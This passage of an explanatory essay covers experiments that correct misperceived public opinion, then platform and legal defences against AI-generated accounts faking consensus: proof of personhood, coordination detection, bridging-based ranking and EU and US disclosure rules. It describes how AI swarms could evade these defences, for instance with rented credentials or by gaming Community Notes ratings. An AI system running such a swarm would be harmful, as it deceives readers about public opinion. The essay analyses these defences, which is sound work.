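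In the carbon tax example, 67 percent of Americans supported the tax but the average guess was 37 percent, so the gap G is 30 points. If a correction moves people halfway to the truth, and each extra point of perceived support makes 0.2 percent of them write to their representative, it produces 3 more letter writers per 100 people. If two-thirds of the change in belief fades within a month, a campaign that asks for letters then gets only 1 more per 100. If b, the effect of each point on behaviour, is zero, the correction produces no more letter writers, even if everyone believes it forever. In the studies that Bursztyn and Yang reviewed, beliefs nearly always changed but behaviour changed less, so b is probably often small.

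Outright rejection of the figure seems to be a lesser problem. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) argues that researchers and journalists made too much of early findings that corrections strengthen false beliefs. Corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

### Women's work in Saudi Arabia

The strongest success comes from Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home in 2017 and husbands commonly had the final say. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and gathered them in groups of about 30 from the same area. The average man knew half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in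 the room had agreed, with a $20 gift card for the closest guess. The average guess was 63 percent.

Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw a chart of how their own group had answered. Finally, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had not seen the chart, 23.5 percent chose the service, compared with 32.0 percent of those who had. The 95 percent interval for this 8.5-point difference runs from about 1 to 16 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. If the men fully believed the chart, it raised their estimates by 24 points on average, and each point of that rise increased sign-ups by about a third of a percentage point.

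The increase came from men who had not overestimated support. They made up three-quarters of the sample, and the chart raised their sign-up rate from 21.4 to 33.5 percent. Among men who had overestimated support, the rate was 30.9 percent without the chart and 28.2 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. This pattern would be expected if beliefs about others drove the decision, but the difference in the chart's effect between the two groups is not statistically significant either (p = 0.115).

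Three to five months later, the survey company phoned the men again and got usable answers from 381.

| Outcome | Men who had not seen the chart (%) | Men who had seen it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wife applied for a job outside the home | 5.8 | 16.2 |
| Wife had an interview for one | 1.1 | 5.8 |
| Wife works outside the home | 7.4 | 9.4 |
| Would sign wife up for driving lessons | 65.3 | 76.4 |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 43.9 | 56.6 |

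The difference in applications is large, but only 11 wives in the informed group and 2 in the other had interviewed for a job. The difference in employment is not statistically significant, and half of it existed before the experiment, when 8.9 percent of wives in the informed group and 7.9 percent in the other worked outside the home. The men reported all of this themselves, and those who had learned that others approve may have been more willing to mention a wife's job search to a stranger on the phone.

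Bursztyn and colleagues concede that they can't easily separate the effect of the changed belief from that of the job service, which sent listings every week. The service alone probably doesn't explain everything, because the chart increased applications by slightly more than it increased sign-ups. Months later, the informed men's guesses were still 13 points higher, about half the original correction, although the question was now about their neighbours in general. But they still guessed only 57 percent, which is far too low if their neighbours think like the men in the room.

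The researchers also checked whether men were hiding their opposition. In a national survey of about 1,500 married men, 82 percent agreed with the statement when asked directly. Other men saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, so nobody could tell what they thought about women's work. Support measured this way was 80 percent.

In a second experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women looking for work a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 percent more pay. It told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82 percent of young married men supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18 to 33 percent, and the share who turned up for the work from 15 to 26 percent. The company recorded who came, so the attendance result doesn't depend on what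 the women said they did.

### Did the men have the wrong impression?

The men in Riyadh could have guessed 63 percent on average without thinking their neighbours were conservative. With the gamma of 0.3 and prior of 50 percent used earlier, the rescaling formula turns an accurate impression of 87 percent into a guess of 64 percent. A man could have correctly sensed that nearly everyone approved, hedged when asked for a number, and then learned the true figure from the chart without changing his impression.

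The chart could still have affected such a man by making him more certain. Someone who thinks his neighbours probably approve may not want to risk being wrong, and a count of their actual answers removes most of the risk.

Still, some men seem to have been mistaken. In the follow-up, the uninformed men put their neighbours' support at 44 percent, which is too low for hedging toward 50 percent to explain. In another national survey, in 2020, men who very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives guessed 40 points too low on average, while those who discussed it very often guessed only 4 points too low. Not discussing the subject may have caused the mistake, but men who expect disapproval also have a reason to avoid discussing it.

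### Correcting the size of groups

Hedging may explain most of the error in people's estimates of group size, in which case they have few mistaken beliefs for the true figures to correct. YouGov tested this kind of correction in spring 2025 with 3,906 Americans, who estimated how many adults are transgender and how many have a gun, a degree, a pet or a car.

Half of the respondents first read, as an aid, that the country has about 260 million adults, that 3 percent of them would be about as many people as live in Washington State, and that 20 percent would be as many as live in California and Illinois combined. This generally lowered their guesses. Guesses about transgender people and gun owners became more accurate, guesses about pet and car owners became less accurate, and the average error across the five groups rose. Both examples were small percentages, which may have pulled every guess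 down. Respondents seem to have taken the examples as a hint about which numbers to type, without getting a better idea of the population.

A separate random half saw the true figures after guessing and then gave their opinions on gun control and on which bathrooms transgender people should use. The figures barely changed these opinions. The survey didn't measure whether people believed the figures. But even if they did, it is hard to see why someone who objects to a bathroom policy on principle would change their mind after learning that it affects 1 percent of adults instead of 20 percent.

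One of YouGov's analyses did suggest an effect among Democrats, whose support for transgender people's access rose by 3 points for each point their estimate moved closer to the true figure. At that rate, fully correcting a guess of 21 percent would raise a person's support by about 60 points. An effect that large should have been obvious when YouGov showed people the true figures, so the result is probably an artefact of the method.

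The experiment can't distinguish between two explanations for these results. People may form their views without regard to a group's size, or they may rely on an impression that was already roughly right. In both cases, a survey can find a huge perception gap and a correction can close it without changing people's political views.

### Correcting beliefs about opponents

People have more reason to care how many of their opponents would use violence. As Druckman (2022) explains in *Misperceptions, Competition, and Support for Democracy*, people who expect an attack may support striking first. Similarly, Republicans and Democrats have little incentive to restrain their own leaders from breaking democratic rules if they think the other party would let its leaders break them. A false belief that the other side has given up on the rules could therefore lead both sides to give up on them.

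*Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans’ support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) found that Democrats and Republicans overestimated their opponents' support for violence, and willingness to engage in it, by 245 to 442 percent. Hedging could produce much of this, since the rescaling formula turns 10 into 34, which is about 240 percent too high. Participants who were shown the true level next to their own guess supported violence 34 percent less than the control group did, and in another experiment, willingness to engage in violence was 44 percent lower. The effect was largest among people with the largest misperceptions, and it was still significant about a month later.

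These percentages are changes from a low starting point. In a later study that measured support for partisan violence on a scale from 0 to 100, the average without any treatment was 10.8, so a 34 percent reduction would be less than 4 points. Participants who have just learned that their opponents' true figure is low may also choose a lower number for themselves, though this is less likely to explain an effect measured a month later. Mernyk and colleagues included only strong partisans in the first of these experiments. Nobody knows how well such answers predict actual violence.

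The later study, the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, tested 25 treatments on 32,059 Americans. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, report that the best treatment for reducing support for undemocratic practices was a correction that told people how few of their opponents supported such practices. It lowered people's own support by 5.8 points from an average of 26.5, and their support for violence by 1.6 points. A video of Democrats and Republicans discovering that the other side was less extreme and less contemptuous than they had thought lowered support for undemocratic practices by 2.2 points and support for violence by 2.8 points.

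Other corrections had smaller effects. A chatbot that showed people how close the parties were on policy reduced dislike of opponents by 3.3 points, while the best treatment, a video of people bonding despite their disagreements, reduced it by 10.5. One correction backfired and increased people's own support for undemocratic practices. It asked them to guess how willing their opponents were to accept terrible events, such as many deaths from COVID-19, to win an election, and then told them that the average opponent was unwilling. The reason for the increase is unclear, but asking such a question may raise a suspicion that the answer doesn't fully remove.

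Most of the effects faded quickly. The researchers retested ten effects on support for undemocratic practices or violence about two weeks later, and only one was still significant. On average, 7 percent of the original effect on undemocratic practices remained. If the best correction faded at that rate, its effect shrank from 5.8 points to 0.4. About half of the effect on violence remained, which is closer to what Mernyk and colleagues found. But half of a 2-point effect is hard to detect.

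Dias, Aarslew and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective at treating democratic ills*, are more pessimistic. They followed 9,810 people over time and found that people's beliefs about the other party varied so much that normal changes would probably outweigh a correction within a month. Beliefs this unstable are also unlikely to be a major cause of hostility. In their own experiments, with 2,846 people, they changed what participants thought about the other party's make-up, policy views and support for undemocratic practices, but this had no consistent effect on hostility or support for violence. Some participants saw and believed false statistics that made their opponents look worse than they had imagined, and their attitudes still didn't change. In the formula, a was well above zero and b was close to zero.

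This conflicts with some earlier work. *The Parties in our Heads*, for example, reported that correcting people's ideas about who belongs to the other party reduced hostility, according to *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*. Dias and colleagues pooled 67 tests from eight papers and judged the overall evidence for corrections weak. The large Challenge study is better evidence than most of those papers, and it suggests that a correction can have a modest immediate effect when people are then asked about the same thing it corrected. It provides much weaker evidence that one correction will make people like their opponents or keep them committed to democracy.

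Politicians would also dispute the figures. In *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, Druckman (2023) gave 1,384 partisans corrections like those in earlier experiments, but for some of them added a warning that polls are unreliable or information that showed the other party in a worse light. Druckman reports that the corrections had no effect when people also received this competing information. Outside an experiment, a party that benefits from fear of its opponents can supply such information every day.

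### When a true figure helps

The Saudi experiment had advantages that these American ones lacked. Most of the men already favoured letting women work outside the home, so the chart only had to correct their belief that other men disapproved. Neighbours can also see whether a man's wife has a job, which gives him reason to worry about their disapproval, while nobody sees an answer about bathrooms in an online survey. The figures were hard to doubt because they came from men in the same room who had answered minutes earlier, and no one publicly disputed them.

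Fear of disapproval may matter even to people who don't share the majority's view. Among the 65 men who opposed women working outside the home, 11 percent signed up without seeing the chart, and roughly twice that share did after seeing it. They may have cared more about their reputation than their principles, or the chart may have changed their minds, but with so few men the difference could also be chance.

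People presumably care more about approval from their own side than from their opponents. *Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes research by You and Lee in which partisans felt more pressure to hate the other party than most of them wanted. Correcting their exaggerated idea of their own party's hostility reduced their dislike of opponents and their support for violence. News about opponents has to work differently, by making them seem less threatening, and it may do so outside the United States too. In an experiment described in *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict*, Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel who learned that the other group overwhelmingly opposed violence became more opposed to it themselves.

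The effect of a correction also depends on who makes it. In three experiments with 1,217 people, summarized in Nieman Lab, corrections of misinformation were 52 percent more likely to backfire when they came from a political opponent. The experiments did not test corrections about public opinion, but a Republican may well doubt a Democrat's figures about what Republicans think.

### When the truth is discouraging

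A true figure can also weaken the behaviour it was meant to encourage. In the experiment by Tiede and his colleagues, learning how many people promised to give made others more willing, but learning how few had given did not. The researchers in Riyadh told men that 87 percent of their group approved of women working outside the home. They could instead have told them that only about 8 percent of the men had a wife who worked outside the home, which was also accurate but might well have put them off.

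Rescaling makes it possible to predict which true figures will discourage people. People tend to overestimate how common rare behaviours are, so the true figure is usually lower than they expected. This is reassuring if the behaviour is political violence or, as in the study by Lee and colleagues, posting toxic comments, but discouraging if it is giving to charity. For anything that most people do or support, the true figure is usually higher than expected, so publishing it should encourage people who want to do it.

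The overall effect also depends on how many people guessed too low and how many too high. In Riyadh, the three-quarters of men who had guessed too low gained 12 points from the chart and the other quarter lost 3, for an average gain of about 8. If the proportions had been reversed, the average gain would have been less than 1 point, even though every man would have learned the true figure.

Finally, reassuring people about others' views on one question may not reassure them on related ones. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women's work. But the pattern was markedly different on questions about how a woman's job affects her family. A husband who learns that his neighbours would let women work may still wonder how they think his wife's job would affect their children.

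## Keeping generated participants from distorting what people see

Published figures correct false impressions after people have formed them, but platforms and governments can also try to stop generated participants from creating them. They can limit who can open accounts, look for accounts that act together, change how software ranks posts, or show readers how many people are behind the posts. No trial has measured how most of these defences affect what readers believe about public opinion, so the case for them is based largely on how they are expected to work.

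### One account per person

An operator can pass for 500 people only if the platform lets one person open 500 accounts. *Proof of personhood* means showing that an account belongs to a distinct human being without revealing which one. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) require that the issuer in such a system give each person at most one credential, and that neither the issuer nor the sites be able to trace where that person uses it.

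In one version, a state offers a credential to everyone who has a tax number, and each person stores it on their phone. When someone joins a forum, their phone sends a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic message proving that it holds a valid credential without revealing which. The forum also receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the person tries to open a second account, the forum receives the same pseudonym and can refuse. Another site receives a different pseudonym, so the two sites can't match their users. The system relies on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break strong cryptography.

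Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, so that no single one controls who can take part. Someone with credentials from five issuers could then open five accounts on a forum that accepted them all, which loosens the limit but still allows far fewer than 500.

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes a version for the European Union, whose member states must offer residents a free digital identity wallet. A registered service would check the wallet and give the person's browser a limited number of anonymous tokens to spend at the sites it visits. The service signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't recognise them later. But people could get around the limit until wallets stop them from using several pseudonyms with the service. Sites also can't tell whether two visits came from the same person, so the tokens would be better for keeping out bots than for counting how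 many people hold a view over several months.

The best-known working system scans people's irises. It belongs to World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that Zoom and several financial firms adopted the system in October 2026. According to Porcelli, World has verified about 18 million people, or roughly one in 450 worldwide, so a public forum that required this verification would exclude nearly everyone.

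Large platforms check only accounts that look suspicious. Reddit announced such checks on 25 March 2026, along with a label for permitted bots (PPC Land, *Reddit bots threaten ad quality*, 2026). Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that most users will never see a check, and that those who do can pass with Face ID or a passkey, a login key stored on a device. X asks suspected bots for a selfie video, Face ID or Touch ID (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026). Face ID shows that a person unlocked a phone, but not whether the same person has already done so for 50 other accounts. These checks make fully automated accounts harder to run, but they don't limit how many accounts each person has.

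### What proof of personhood costs and misses

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, so credentials based on such documents would exclude roughly a tenth of the world. Hostile governments could deny credentials to dissidents. People might also say less online if they feared being identified by their credentials, even if the cryptography made this impossible. Some of that fear would be justified, because sites can still track people through their browsers and network addresses. If people kept quiet, proof of personhood would remove some real voices along with the fake ones, and the views that are riskiest to express would look rarer than they are.

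Making the check optional avoids some of this, but readers may then discount anyone who hasn't taken it. Verified users, though, could answer false accusations of being a bot.

People can also rent out their credentials. Porcelli recounts that outsiders rented identities verified by Idena, an earlier system that tested everyone at the same time. If each account could comment only once, planting the 400 comments that brought view A level in the earlier discussion would take 400 rented credentials. At an assumed $20 each, these would cost $8,000, but a forum a tenth the size would take only 40 credentials, costing $800, so proof of personhood protects small forums least.

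Verification also doesn't affect what verified people post. Porcelli's design deliberately lets people use programs to act for them within their own quota, and a machine may still have produced a verified person's page. Reddit's rules allow people to write posts with AI, according to a report reposted on longform.social, though moderators can forbid it in their own communities. Adler and colleagues accept that someone could spread AI-written falsehoods from a verified account, but they expect these to spread less without other accounts to amplify them. That seems right for synthetic consensus, which needs many apparent people. But verification doesn't help with AI editing that makes thousands of real users sound more certain or extreme than they are, or with a few real people who post far more than everyone else.

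### Looking for accounts that act together

Platforms can also look for groups of accounts whose behaviour would be very unlikely if they were independent. Suppose two accounts each share 20 of the 10,000 news articles published in a week, chosen at random. On average they will have 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04, articles in common. The chance that they have five or more in common is less than one in a billion. But a platform with 100,000 accounts has about 5 billion pairs to compare, so it should expect one or two such pairs by chance.

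The larger problem is that real people don't choose articles at random. Trade union members who receive an email asking them to share the same five articles will look like a botnet. Schroeder and colleagues, who described the threat from AI swarms, acknowledge that genuine grassroots campaigns also come in bursts and are hard to distinguish from malicious ones, but they give no error rates. They also expect operators to train swarms to imitate the patterns of real campaigns, which would make the two even harder to tell apart.

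Falsely flagging real participants also creates a perception gap. Suppose 1,000 real people comment, 300 of them in favour of view A, and 100 of those supporters use a campaign group's wording. If the platform hides these 100 comments as coordinated, A's apparent share falls from 30 to 22 percent, even though the hidden comments came from people who hold that view. This would most harm groups that rely on templates because their members have little time or don't write the language well.

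Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously, with public audits to prevent misuse. The detectors would judge whether accounts are independent and authentic, so nobody would have to rule on whether political claims are true. Platforms would also have to disclose promptly when they flag an account and let people challenge mistakes. The researchers don't expect companies to do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest putting pressure on companies through advertising markets and app stores, but warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

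They also propose optional "AI shields" that would label posts that probably come from a swarm, explain why, and let users hide them or move them down the feed. A swarm's operator could attack this system too, by having its accounts report real opponents as bots. Labels also may not fully undo a post's effect. In the experiment with forged comments about Russia, warning readers in advance gave only limited protection.

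Detection helps against coordinated AI-generated accounts, including those with valid rented credentials. It does nothing about independent people who are more vocal than others, and little about a single account that convinces a small forum.

### Ranking that rewards agreement across divides

Most ranking software rewards posts that get a lot of reactions, so 500 fake accounts can promote a post by liking it. An alternative, often called *bridging-based ranking*, rewards posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. X uses this method in Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts and rate each other's notes. In simplified form, its software treats each rating as

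rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ (mu) is the average rating and i_u is how generous the rater tends to be. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is high when a note suits the rater's side. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of their side, and the note needs a high i_n to appear.

Suppose μ is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and 80 raters lean left (f_u = −1) while 20 lean right (f_u = 1). A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful. If every left-leaning rater finds a note helpful and no right-leaning rater does, the note has 80 percent approval. But in the formula, the note's slant fully accounts for the split between the two sides, so i_n is 0. A second note that 70 percent of each side find helpful has an i_n of 0.2 and ranks higher, despite its lower approval.

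An operator can defeat ranking across divides by faking agreement between the two sides. If 14 generated accounts spent some weeks rating notes as right-leaning users do, and then rated the first note helpful, its right-leaning approval would rise from 0 to 41 percent and its i_n to just above 0.2, putting it ahead of the second note. This kind of ranking therefore still depends on knowing which accounts belong to real people. X requires Community Notes contributors to have a unique phone number, which Adler and colleagues cite as a rule against fake accounts, though they consider phone numbers a weak barrier.

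If platforms ranked ordinary posts this way, hostile posts from a small minority would reach fewer people. In the forum described earlier, 10 of 100 members wrote 40 percent of the posts. If the forum showed each of their posts to half as many readers as other posts, their share of what people see would fall to 25 percent. Showing each one to one-sixth as many readers would lower it to 10 percent, which is their share of the membership.

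Showing readers more of the posts that both sides like should help most with exaggerated ideas about political opponents, but it could also create a new error. If 48 percent of the public strongly support a policy and the rest strongly oppose it, readers would see fewer posts arguing for either side and might conclude that few people care about the policy.

The closest trial is the ten-day experiment on X described earlier, but the researchers moved hostile posts up or down instead of rewarding agreement between the parties. They also did not measure participants' estimates of how common any view was.

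### Showing how many people are behind the posts

Readers could judge opinion better if platforms told them how many different people hold a view, or how few accounts produce a kind of content. A forum might state that 10 of its members wrote 60 of the 150 posts about a street closure. How useful such a count is depends on what the platform counts. The table shows the apparent share of view A in the discussion with 1,000 real participants, 30 percent of whom support it.

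| Source of 500 extra comments for A | Share of comments (%) | Share of accounts (%) | Share of verified people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generated accounts, 10 comments each | 53 | 33 | 30 |
| 500 generated accounts, 1 comment each | 53 | 53 | 30 |
| 500 generated accounts with rented credentials | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 50 real supporters who each have AI write 10 more | 53 | 30 | 30 |

Counting accounts instead of posts corrects for people who post a lot, which proof of personhood alone does not do. But if 500 of the accounts were fake, counting them would make a false majority look as credible as an official statistic.

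Even an accurate count of the people who comment leaves out everyone who says nothing. A platform could instead survey a random sample of its verified members. With 400 answers, the result would usually be within 5 percentage points of opinion among members willing to answer. The survey would reflect the views of members who don't comment better than any count of comments, though the platform's members may still differ from the public.

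It is unclear how much a count beside the posts would help readers. Lee and colleagues tested a correction about toxic Reddit accounts that had some good effects, but people read it in a survey, not beside posts in a feed. In Weaver and colleagues' research, repetition swayed even participants who knew they were seeing copies, so a count might not remove the effect of seeing the same opinion repeatedly.

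### Disclosure rules in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies and other organisations to disclose certain uses of AI. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The DPO Centre, a consultancy, says that amendments that came into force six days earlier gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems but did not delay Article 50's main duties.

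Providers, the companies that develop AI systems or offer them under their own name, must design interactive systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list bots on social networks as an example of such interactive systems. AI agents should also disclose whom they are acting for.

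Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Standard editing that doesn't substantially change the input or its meaning is exempt. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), Anthropic says that its marked text will look no different to readers and that it plans to offer a detection tool. Text watermarks usually work by slightly favouring some words over others, so a comment of one or two sentences contains little evidence of a watermark. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer may also be able to leave the mark out.

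Deployers, meaning those who use AI professionally, have a separate duty to visibly label AI text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics. The text is exempt if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check doesn't count as proper review, and the guidelines say that the identity of the responsible person or organisation should be easy to find, so a covert campaign could hardly use this exception. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

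The labelling duty has large gaps for content that affects perceived opinion. It doesn't apply to someone who has a chatbot write political comments in their spare time. The guidelines also exclude short texts that don't convey knowledge, opinions or facts, and messages in small closed groups. The AI Act doesn't require platforms to label other people's AI content that they only pass on, though the European Commission encourages them to keep existing marks. Honest organisations will probably comply, but an operator already impersonating 500 citizens has little reason to. Labels also don't correct the slant that AI editing can add to real people's posts, and Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that existing EU law may not be enough to address this.

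The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to public debate and elections. The assessment must consider fake accounts and automated manipulation. Platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Unlike Article 50, the law covers both fake accounts and ranking, but it leaves the choice of measures largely to the platform. It doesn't require proof of personhood, ranking across divides or a count of distinct people. Its risk duties also don't apply to small local forums.

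### Bot laws in US states

Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated, so it does not cover a person who pastes AI text into their own account. It probably also does not cover a network of bots that fakes support for a planning decision on which nobody votes. The law does not require platforms to find bots. Utah and Maine have disclosure rules for AI that deals with consumers, but these concern commerce, not political comments.
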